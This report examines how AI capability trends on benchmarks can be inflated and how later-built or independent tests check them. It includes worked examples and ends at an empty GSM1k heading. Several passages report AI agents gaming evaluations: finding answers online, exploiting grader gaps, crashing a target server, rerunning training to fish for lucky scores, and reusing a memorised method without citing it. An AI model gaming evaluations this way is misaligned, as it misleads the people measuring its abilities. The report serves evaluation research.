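# Later-built and independent benchmarks as checks on measured trends in AI capability

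## How a benchmark trend can rise without a matching rise in ability

An AI benchmark is a standard test that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. New models keep scoring higher than old ones, and people use this rise to measure how fast AI is improving. Scores can also rise because a developer has fitted a model to one particular test, on purpose or not. To check for this, researchers mainly either run the models on a later-built benchmark, with questions written after the models were trained, or compare the trend with one from an independent measurement system, which has its own tasks and scoring and, ideally, its own staff. Each check misses some causes of a misleading rise, so this section describes the causes first.

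### Benchmarks, scores and saturation

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The score is normally the percentage of questions a model gets right. A capability trend plots the scores of successive models against their release dates, and people quote its slope as the pace of progress.

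An error that inflates benchmark scores makes the trend too steep if it grows from one model to the next. If leaked answers add the same three points to every model's score, all the scores are too high but the trend is correct.

A single test can track a trend only until the top models score near the maximum, when it no longer separates them. Researchers call this saturation. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, several leading models have passed 90%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers report no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took longer to saturate, but it now has too, according to *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and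 Zhang (2026) explain saturation with a simple model in which a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability and provides almost no information when it is far below that level.

How common saturation is depends on where one draws the line. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, built an index from the gap between the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

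R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, so an index near 1 means that the gap is small relative to the noise. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). That count is uncertain because the index uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, which keeps very large tests from dominating but inflates the noise. For a 500-question test whose top five models score from 90% to 93%, the index is 0.88, which is high, but with the true number of questions it would be about 0.05, which is low. The sensitivity check by Akhtar and colleagues shows the same pattern, with only 18% of the benchmarks staying in the same band after that switch, although their ranking hardly changed. They also found no sign that private tests, whose questions stay hidden, saturate more slowly,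 but only four of the 60 were private.

Evaluators keep retiring old tests and writing new ones, so a trend has to span several tests. A score of 95% on an old test can't be compared directly with a score of 30% on a new one, which is why Epoch AI, for example, fits many benchmarks to a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Training, cutoffs and a confusing term

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then covers fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. The training cutoff is the date of the latest material in the training data, and it usually falls some months before release. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* specification page gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, 2026. A test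 that first appeared in March 2026 would therefore be later-built for that model, even though it came out before the model did. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so the same test could serve as a later-built test for all three models.

Some writers call a test built after a model was trained a "post-training benchmark". "Later-built" is a clearer term, because post-training is also a stage of model development, and a benchmark called PostTrainBench measures how well AI systems can post-train other models.

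### Five sources of a higher score

Suppose a new model beats its predecessor on the same test. The gain in score, ΔS, is a sum:

ΔS = A + P + L + W + U + ε

A stands for wider ability, P for practice on the type of task, L for leaked questions, W for luck from repeated selection, U for changes in set-up and grading, and ε for plain chance. Esposito and Zhang similarly write a score as latent quality plus systematic bias plus noise. The sum here splits their bias term into its main causes.

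A model's benchmark score can rise because the model has become better at that kind of problem in general, but practice on the task type can produce the same rise. A developer who wants better results on a coding benchmark can train a model on thousands of similar problems without using the benchmark's own questions. The model will learn some programming this way, along with habits that help only in that format. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites work on word problems in which high-scoring models often failed when the experimenters renamed the characters, altered the numbers or added an irrelevant clause.

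Scores can also rise because of contamination, which is the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out. *LeakScale* (2026) found in controlled experiments that exposure to the exact tasks raised scores by 3 to 11 percentage points.

When a developer trains several variants of a model, runs them all on one test and publishes the best result, luck can inflate the published score. The winner is probably both a bit better than the others and a bit luckier on those questions, and the luck will not repeat on new ones. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it for benchmarks as the gap between the winner's score on the questions that guided the search and the score the same search procedure would produce on fresh questions. *The Leaderboard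 Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

How much selection inflates a score depends on how alike the variants are, as Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show. Under their statistical model, if k variants are equally good and their scores correlate at ρ, the expected inflation works out as

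W = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(k)

Here σ is the sampling error of one score, and m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.16 for five draws and 2.0 for 27. Identical variants (ρ = 1) produce no inflation, however many there are. Outsiders know neither k nor ρ. Yang and Chen could examine a family of related models directly, but even there the correlation they got was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects.

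A change in set-up can raise a benchmark score even when the model stays the same. The set-up includes the prompt, the tools, the computation a model may use on each question, and the scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model its task and carries out its actions. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

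The swings are larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses the provider's own memory features. Within the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. A chart that began with the 62.7% score and ended with the 99.9% score would show a 37-point rise with no change of model. OpenAI argues that the richer harness matches how people actually use its models, so the standard one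 understates their ability. That is a fair argument about how to measure a model's level of ability, but a trend needs comparable conditions at every point, whichever harness is used.

Grading can also count cheating as success. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe two ways a model can cheat. It can find the solution during the run, for example on the web, or exploit a gap in the automatic scoring. Successful cheating of either kind occurred in a few tenths of a percent of runs on the two public benchmarks they searched, but in at least 4.8% on an internal security benchmark, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The way evaluators count such runs can greatly change a result. METR (2026), a group that tests AI agents, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol,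 the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and METR considered neither number robust.

Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with independent runs and found that most agreed closely, so the problems above don't mean that developers' published figures are mostly wrong. Among the exceptions was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic had reported 65% and Epoch AI measured 55%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings. But rerunning the same questions checks only the set-up and grading, and doesn't remove the effect of leaked questions on the score.

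### One gain of 20 points, taken apart

Suppose a test has 500 questions. Last year's model got 300 right (60%), with no leaks, special practice or selection. This year's model gets 400 right (80%). An investigator with full access to the developer's records could work out how much of the 20-point gain came from each of those three factors and how much came from greater ability.

She first reruns the new model with last year's tools, prompt and computation, and marks as failures the runs in which it tricked the grader. It gets 385 right, so U is 3 points. The developer had published the best of five variants. With a sampling error of 1.8 points and a correlation of 0.75 between variants, the formula for W gives 1 point, which leaves 380. Next she finds 40 of the questions in the training data. A copy of the model trained without them still answers 25 of the 40, so the leak added 15 correct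 answers, or 3 points, and the count drops to 365. Finally, she has the developer train a copy without the drills on this type of question. It gets 345, so P is 4 points. That is still 45 more than last year's 300, so wider ability accounts for 9 of the 20 points gained.

The correction for leaked questions is easy to get wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives leaked items no credit, which lowers four models' averages by 1.3 to 16.6 points. In the example here, if the new model had answered all 40 leaked questions correctly, that rule would subtract 8 points instead of the correct 3, because it also removes credit for questions the model could have solved unaided. The order of the steps matters too. A model may be able to answer some questions using either a leaked answer or a better tool, and the gain on those questions is attributed to whichever cause the investigator removes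 last. The parts of the sum are therefore not fully separable.

Chance also limits how finely a gain can be split into parts. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference on 500 questions is 2.8 points. A gain of 20 points is far larger than that, but a part worth 1 or 3 points could not be detected from a single pair of scores. Small differences on real leaderboards have the same problem. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads by one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked statistical support, even before any correction for selection.

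The way unfinished questions are counted can also change a real score. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model scored 84.0% on the hardest part of GPQA when only the questions on which it reached an answer were counted, and 62.6% when unfinished questions were counted as wrong. On a newer and larger set of questions in the same subjects, it scored 54.7%. The scoring convention therefore accounts for 21 points of the 29-point gap, and exposure to the test accounts for at most 8. The effect of exposure may be smaller still, since the newer questions could be harder.

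### What each check removes

Outsiders almost never have the investigator's access. They also rarely know how hard an evaluator worked to draw out a model's best performance. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents and found that 13% reported this, although the coders disagreed often enough that the figure is rough. But outsiders can use other tests to see which parts of the gain disappear.

| Part of the gain | On a later-built test | On a second measurement system | What survives both |
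|---|---|---|---|
| Wider ability (A) | Stays | Stays, if the system measures the same ability | All of it |
| Practice on the task type (P) | Mostly stays if the new test copies the old format | Partly goes if the tasks look different | Practice that helps on both sets of tasks |
| Leaked questions (L) | Nearly all goes | Goes only if the system's own questions have not leaked | Help from reworded old questions or published source material |
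| Selection luck (W) | Goes, unless developers also pick models by the new test | Goes, on the same condition | Very little |
| Set-up (U) | Stays, unless all models get comparable conditions | Goes only if its evaluators hold conditions level | Extra tools or computation for newer models in both |
| Cheating during the run (U) | Stays if the new grader has gaps or the answers are within reach | Goes only if someone reviews the transcripts | Cheating that both sets of evaluators miss |

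The column for later-built tests draws heavily on Angulo and colleagues, who classify leaks by the safeguard each one gets past. Keeping a test private prevents only direct leaks of its questions. Building a test later doesn't help if its new questions follow old templates, and no safeguard on the training data can stop a model from looking up answers during the run.

In the invented example, a later-built test of equal difficulty that kept the old format and the new model's more generous set-up would remove the effects of the leaks and the selection luck and show a gain of 16 points. Wider ability accounts for less than half of the original gain, but readers could easily conclude from this result that four-fifths of it was genuine. A second testing system that used the same conditions for both models, reviewed transcripts and tasks that looked different might show a gain of 11 points, if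 half of the practice still helped there.

### Real improvement and construct validity

From here on, "real improvement" means a gain that carries over to new tests of the same ability, and a gain that does not carry over is "test-specific". The 9 points of wider ability count as real, and so does any part of the practice that still helps when the format changes. Whether a gain counts as real depends heavily on how broadly the ability is defined. Bean and colleagues study construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what it is supposed to measure. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use its results to make claims about "logical reasoning".

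Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% came with evidence that they test the ability they are meant to test (construct validity), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most (78.2%) defined what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. The review may miss tests that companies publish outside these conferences, so it is a better guide to academic practice than to the tests in the latest product announcements.

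A later-built or independent benchmark can have the same weak validity as the old one. The review's example is AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers. A new AIME paper from after the training cutoff would be free of leaks but would have the same limitation.

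Real improvement on a benchmark also does not establish that a model will be useful at work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. ARC Prize considers GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on its own test real progress, but says the test's games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Even if a model repeated that result on any number of new games, an employer might still not know how it would handle a vague assignment.

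## Building a test after the models were trained

The value of a later-built test depends on when each model was trained, because questions absent from one model's training data can appear in a later model's.

### The building procedure

The builder first fixes the list of models to compare and notes the latest plausible training cutoff for each. Every question should date from after the latest of these cutoffs. Suppose the older model has a cutoff of October 2025 and the newer one a cutoff of January 2026. Questions from December 2025 could have leaked only to the newer model, which would make the measured trend too steep, so every question should date from February 2026 or later. Fixing the list in advance also keeps the builder from dropping a model because its score is inconvenient.

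The builder then chooses a source of questions. If the aim is to check a rise on an older test, the new questions should cover the same abilities in about the same proportions. Otherwise a smaller gain may only mean that the new test measures something else. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks in their review took all their questions from datasets that happened to be easy to get, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. Because a recently published test can contain old questions, the builder has to check the age of the questions to know whether the test is later-built.

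The difficulty of a new test matters a great deal when a model's score on it is compared with the model's score on the old test, but less when two models answer the same new questions and neither scores close to 0% or 100%. If a model scores 80% on the old test and 70% on the new one, the drop could come from leaks in the old test or from harder questions in the new one. To check whether the tests are equally hard, researchers usually give them to similar groups of people and compare the scores, although questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review came with a comparison to human performance. An old model whose training cutoff precedes both tests can also help compare their difficulty, because neither test can have leaked into its training data.

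The number of questions decides how small a difference the test can detect. When two models answer the same n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Here b is the share of questions that only the newer model gets right, and c is the share that only the older one gets right. If b is 15% and c is 5%, the newer model leads by 10 points, and with 200 questions the standard error is 3.1 points. If the models had instead scored 70% and 60% on two separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error would be 4.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point lead at the usual 5% significance level, the builder needs about 150 shared questions, or about 350 in each of two separate sets.

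Someone also has to check the answer key. Errors in the key flatten a trend because they lower strong models' scores the most, since weak models would have missed many of those questions anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report that accompanied the model's release, describes such a check on ProgramBench. In this benchmark, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, and hidden tests grade the copy. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 90% on the hidden tests.

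Finally, the builder runs old and new models under the same set-up, preferably in the same weeks. Published scores for the older models are a poor substitute. When Anthropic changed its set-up for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it reran its earlier models, and their scores no longer matched its previous system cards. The grader is also part of the set-up. The AI model that originally graded DRACO, a test of long research reports, is no longer available, so Anthropic used another. DRACO's developers had found that the choice of grading model can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking. Switching graders partway through a trend could therefore produce a large jump or stall unrelated to the models being tested.

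### Four sources of new questions

| Source | What it controls | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched remake | Leaked questions, with format and difficulty close to the old test's | Practice on the old format | Question writers and human test-takers |
| Questions dated after the cutoff | Leaked questions, with little room for the builder to pick favourites | Practice, restated old problems, uneven difficulty | Small batches that soon become public |
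| Machine-generated problems | Exact copies of questions, and coverage of the subject | Leaked source material, errors of the generating model | Expert checking |
| Wholly new task design | Leaked questions and practice on the old format | Whether the new task measures the same ability | Expert time to design tasks and often to grade them |

A matched remake is the most direct check on an old score, since the builder tries to change nothing except whether the models could have seen the questions. Repeating the original procedure can be hard, though. If the original builders discarded every question that the models of the day could answer, applying the same filter with today's models will produce a much harder test, and applying it with the old models requires access to them. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone adapting an earlier benchmark should document the changes and report results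 on both versions.

Dated questions take less work to produce because other people write them anyway. Competitions set new problems every year, and software projects receive new bug reports every day. To turn a bug report into a test question, the builder restores the code to its state just before the fix and grades the model's repair with the project's own tests. The bug is new, but the model may have been trained on the surrounding code, and a model with web access may find the fix online.

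ArXivMath, a benchmark from the MathArena project, gets new problems every month. Its maintainers extract them from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers and filter them with automated and manual checks. To avoid contamination, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 only on the March and April 2026 releases, which left 71 problems. The model scored 71.8%, against 71.5% for GPT-5.5 and 64.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With so few problems, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to rank the three models with confidence. Anthropic took its competitors' scores from MathArena's leaderboard rather than running those models itself.

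Language models can write far more questions. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, built a system called FLAME that writes multiple-choice problems from textbooks. An expert picks the books, and one model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) summarises a chapter and works out a multi-step solution before writing a question that the solution answers. A second model (Claude Opus 4.6) checks the steps, and the first repairs any faults. Starting from the solution makes the answer key easier to verify, because the checker has to follow a solution instead of finding one. It also lets a model write questions that it cannot reliably answer. Both models were among the 12 tested, and even the best of the 12 missed half the questions on personal finance.

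FLAME produced 1,854 problems for $515, or about 28 cents each. Checking a sample of them cost much more, because it took two experts 118 hours, at roughly 24 minutes per problem. In the random part of the sample, they found 3 wrong answers among 100 machine-learning problems and none among 102 finance problems. Islam and colleagues compare this favourably with published error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The comparison looks fair for finance, but a sample of 100 with 3 errors is too small to show that the machine-learning set has a lower error rate than GSM8K.

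To check whether questions had leaked into training data, Islam and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in a question and asked models to guess it, which is hard without having memorised the question. Models succeeded much less often on the FLAME problems than on older benchmarks. That is good evidence that the training data did not contain exact copies of the problems, but the source textbooks date from 2012 to 2023, and the models may well have been trained on them. Islam and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality of the questions is limited by the models that generated them. This matters for measuring a trend, because a later model that is more capable than those that wrote the answer key will lose marks wherever it is right and the key is wrong.

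An entirely new test can be built from unpublished research. *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (unwire.hk, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 small research problems in theoretical physics that Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, and a colleague collected from other physicists. Each problem would take a leading researcher about a day, and its contributor either gave up the chance to publish the result elsewhere or did a small piece of research specially for the test. Running GPT-6 Astra on all 50 problems cost about $116.

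The contributors' problems were a useful test for only a short time. In September 2026 the leading models solved about 60% of the problems. On the finished set, GPT-6 Astra first scored nearly 90%. The team then gave it the human answers to compare with its own, and it pointed out subtle mistakes in several of them. After a review, its score rose to 49 out of 50, so errors in the answer key had lowered its score by about 8 points. A fair correction would regrade every model with the new key and recheck some of the answers on which GPT-6 Astra and the old key agreed, since both could be wrong. Raju does not plan a second set, because the contributors have already submitted the hardest problems they could produce.

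Some new designs have no answer key. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers wrote down their research questions, and AI agents had six days to answer them. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents could not have found the results in their training data or online. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The organisers also spent more than a hundred hours reading logs to understand two cases, and few groups could do that for enough cases to draw a trend.

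### Dating the models and the questions

Test builders usually rely on the developer's stated training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check it independently. The team collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from the main stories, and selected 1,713 by hand, or about seven for each week. The same language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it agrees with the correct one. When the questions are in date order, a tested model's scores should drop where its training data ends.

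An algorithm called PELT finds the drops by splitting the series of scores into segments. In its usual form for changes in an average, it chooses the split that minimises

Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × (number of breaks)

Each extra break makes the segments fit better but adds a penalty, β, so the method places a break only where the change is clear. It can find several breaks in one model. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps may correspond to different stages of training.

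The table below combines results from their paper with some from the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Drops measured by LLMLagBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 |
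| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 |

A test built before a model's stated cutoff is not necessarily safe to use, even if it was built after the measured drop in the model's knowledge. LLMLagBench estimates the earliest probable limit of that knowledge, while the test's builder needs the last date of any training data. Data from between those dates may give the model partial knowledge of many things. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.50 on events from December 2024, 0.62 on those from February 2025 and 0.46 on those from April, months after its measured drop. A test from April 2025 could therefore have been in its training data. A stated cutoff can also be too early. GPT-3.5 Turbo had partial knowledge of events up to about seven months after its stated cutoff. The cautious choice is to take the later of the stated and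 measured dates and add a few months.

Asking a model for its cutoff is no substitute for measuring it. Grok 4 gave November 2023 as its cutoff, a year earlier than both its developer's date and the measured one. A model may also refuse to discuss events after its declared cutoff even though its training data covered them, so a refusal can be mistaken for ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after its second drop. The LLMLagBench questions stop in October 2025, so they cannot confirm the January 2026 cutoff that Anthropic states for its more recent models.

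Updates after release add to the uncertainty about a model's cutoff. If people can download a model's weights, its cutoff can't be later than its release date, because that copy does not change. Pęzik and colleagues warn that the release date is less reliable for a model available only through its developer's online service. The developer can train the model further or replace it while keeping the name, so the test's builder should record the exact version and the date of every run. Someone can also train downloaded weights on newer text and release the result as a new model with a later cutoff.

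The answer to a question may also have been available before the question's own date. One draft question for LLMLagBench, taken from an April 2022 news story, was which horse had won the 2021 Grand National, which a model could have learned a year earlier. Another was the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Human reviewers rejected both, along with about four-fifths of all the drafts. Mathematics and programming problems need the same scrutiny, but it is harder because a new problem can repeat an old one with different names and numbers. The test's builder can search older collections for problems that use the same method, but the search will miss some.

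### What a private test reveals when it runs

Keeping a test off the internet protects it until it is first run on someone else's computers. If a model is available only through its developer's service, the evaluator has to send the questions to that service. If the model works as an agent, the service also receives the files it opens and the results of its commands. METR, for instance, ran its software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol through access that OpenAI provided. The evaluator can withhold the answer key, but a developer that stored the questions could have experts or a stronger model work out the answers.

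Exposing test questions to a developer can affect its next model, though not the one being tested, whose training is over. If an evaluator runs a private test on one version in January and on its successor in September, the developer has had the questions for eight months, and the test is no longer reliably later-built for the second version. This weakens the evidence even if the questions were never used in training, because outsiders can't easily check what happened to the stored text.

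Contracts offer some protection. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account because METR had received sensitive information. The owner of a private test needs a promise from the developer not to keep the questions or train on them. Evaluators can also split the questions at random into several sets of similar difficulty and use each set only once, running all the models on it together. This works only while the older models are still available, and the smaller sets give less precise results. Evaluators who run downloadable models on their own machines can avoid exposing the questions, unless they allow web access, since a model may then enter a question into a search engine.

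### Claude Opus 4.8 on the 2026 olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students, with six problems that require written proofs. The 2026 contest took place on March 21 and 22. Anthropic says it had already collected "almost all" of the training data for Claude Opus 4.8 by then, and it is confident that none of the problems leaked. Anthropic's stated cutoff for both Opus 4.8 and the previous model, Opus 4.7, is January 2026, so the contest is a later-built test for both models.

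Opus 4.8 scored 96.7%, averaged over ten attempts at each problem, and Opus 4.7 scored 69.3% under similar settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrote each proof, then it and two Anthropic models marked the rewritten proof against a fixed scheme. The lowest of the three marks counted. Anthropic also made the models being tested, but because only the lowest mark counted, no single lenient judge could raise a score.

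The test's later date therefore makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation for the 27-point lead. It is less clear how much of the lead would hold on other problems, because the test has only six and 27 points is worth about 1.6 of them. Making ten attempts reduces the effect of chance in any single run, but not the effect of which problems were chosen. If the whole lead came from two problems and the models tied on the other four, its standard error across problems would be about 17 points, but the error would be far smaller if the lead was spread evenly over all six.

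Practice may also have contributed to the result. Decades of olympiad problems are public, and training on proofs of such problems would help on the 2026 paper even without a leak. Selection luck can't be fully ruled out either, because Anthropic released the model two months after the contest and could have seen the scores of candidate versions before then. The result is good evidence that Opus 4.8 is better than its predecessor at new olympiad problems, but much weaker evidence that it is better at mathematics in general.

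### A test that expired before publication

Epoch AI applied the same idea to research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye describe an evaluation in which AI agents had to invent a new post-training method. The yardstick was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-made technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. The result is a share of the human gain:

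share = (agent's method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method)

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part within the rules. Even that part seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A grader who accepted the agents' write-ups would have counted these lucky scores as progress.

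The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, the same month as Fable 5's stated cutoff. Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, developers released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose newer training data probably included the paper. Both models showed signs of having memorised the paper's details. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO", built its method on a partial reconstruction of the technique and did not mention the source. It scored higher than any other model, which Owen and Bye attribute mostly to memory.

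The test no longer measured invention for these two newer models. A chart from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would show a rise, but the two effectively faced different tasks, since GPT-5.6 Sol had to find an idea and GPT-6 Astra had to carry out one it already knew. The newer models' results still have some value as a measure of execution, because knowing the method was not enough for either model to match the original paper's score.

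Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the evaluation. Each repeat will need a human discovery more recent than the newest model's training data, and discoveries vary in difficulty. A later model that recovers 40% of a different paper's gain might be a better researcher than GPT-5.6 Sol, or it might have been tested on an easier paper. To find out which, Epoch AI would have to run the older models on the new paper too, and each attempt costs thousands of dollars in computing.

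## Comparing results on the old test and the new one

Once a builder has run old and new models on both tests, readers can see whether scores fell from the old test to the new one, whether the ranking of the models held, and whether newer models kept their lead over older ones. The fall in scores is usually the most striking result, but only the lead tests a trend, because a trend is made of differences between successive models. If every model loses ten points, those differences stay the same, and the new questions may just be harder. The ranking is a weak check because a newer model can lose most of its lead and still finish ahead.

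### How much of a gain survives

Suppose an older model scores 60% on the old test and a newer one scores 80%. On a matched remake they score 57% and 70%. The newer model is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 13. The retained gain is the new lead as a share of the old one:

retained gain = (70 − 57) / (80 − 60) = 65%

Percentage points are an awkward unit for comparing leads across tests, because a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Statisticians often convert a score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the lead was 0.98 on the old test and is 0.57 on the remake, or 58% as large. The choice of unit matters more for high scores. Two models that score 90% and 95% on an easy test could score 67% and 81% on a harder one with the same lead in log-odds, even though the gap would grow from 5 points to 14.

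Chance could explain the whole loss in this example. If each test has 500 questions and the four scores are independent, the 7-point loss has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. The true share of the gain retained could be anywhere from a third to slightly more than 100%. With 2,000 questions in each test, the margin would be 4 points.

A paired analysis narrows the margin of error without any new questions. Both models answered the same questions within each test, so the builder can use the formula for shared questions from the previous section, which depends only on the questions where the two models differ. Suppose that the newer model alone was right on 25% of questions on the old test and the older one alone on 5%, and that these shares were 20% and 7% on the remake. The margin is then 6.3 points, slightly less than the 7-point loss. The size of the loss is still very uncertain,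 because the gain on the remake could be anywhere from about 40% to 95% of the gain on the old test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point loss, the builder would need about 820 questions in each test with pairing and about 1,370 without it.

### The rebuilt ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a model's task is to name the object in each one. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost a decade, so many suspected that part of the progress was specific to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this by repeating the original procedure to build a new test of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the named object. They also built a 2,000-image remake of CIFAR-10,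 a similar test with much smaller pictures.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When a model was scored as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses, the best model's drop was equal to about five years of progress. Taken alone, these drops could suggest that much of the decade's progress was not real.

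The comparison between models gave a very different picture. The ranking hardly changed, and the scores of the ImageNet models lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.11 additional points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the figure was 1.69. If much of the later models' lead had come from overfitting to the old test images, both figures should have been below 1.

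Whether the remakes show more progress than the originals depends on the unit. On CIFAR-10, an older method called random features scored 85.6% on the original test and 73.1% on the remake, while the best model scored 98.4% and 95.5%. The gain from the older method to the best model on the remake is 175% of the gain on the original in percentage points, but 88% in log-odds. Recht and colleagues got their best fit with a related scale based on the normal distribution, on which the figure is almost exactly 100%. On all three scales, most of the gain on the original test also appears on the remake.

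To find out why the scores fell, Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. All the labels were correct, and the versions differed only in how often workers had picked the images as examples of their class. On the version whose selection rates were closest to the original's, models scored an average of 11.8 points lower than on the old test. On the version with the most frequently picked images, they scored 2.1 points higher. Changing how the images were selected therefore changed the average score by about 14 points, roughly the whole range of scores among the neural networks developed after AlexNet, the oldest one tested. This makes harder images the most likely cause of the fall. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated all the models' old scores equally, but that would not have changed the trend.

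They also proposed a simple model of how difficulty affects scores. Each AI model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a position on the normal scale into a percentage. On that scale, a higher average difficulty μ lowers every model by the same amount and leaves the leads alone, but a wider spread σ shrinks every lead. If σ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, each lead falls to 62% of its former size, even if nobody fitted any model to the old test. That is close to the loss in the worked example. A matched remake therefore has to match the spread of difficulty as well as the average, and a builder who compares only average human scores will miss the difference.

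### GSM1k, a remake of GSM8K

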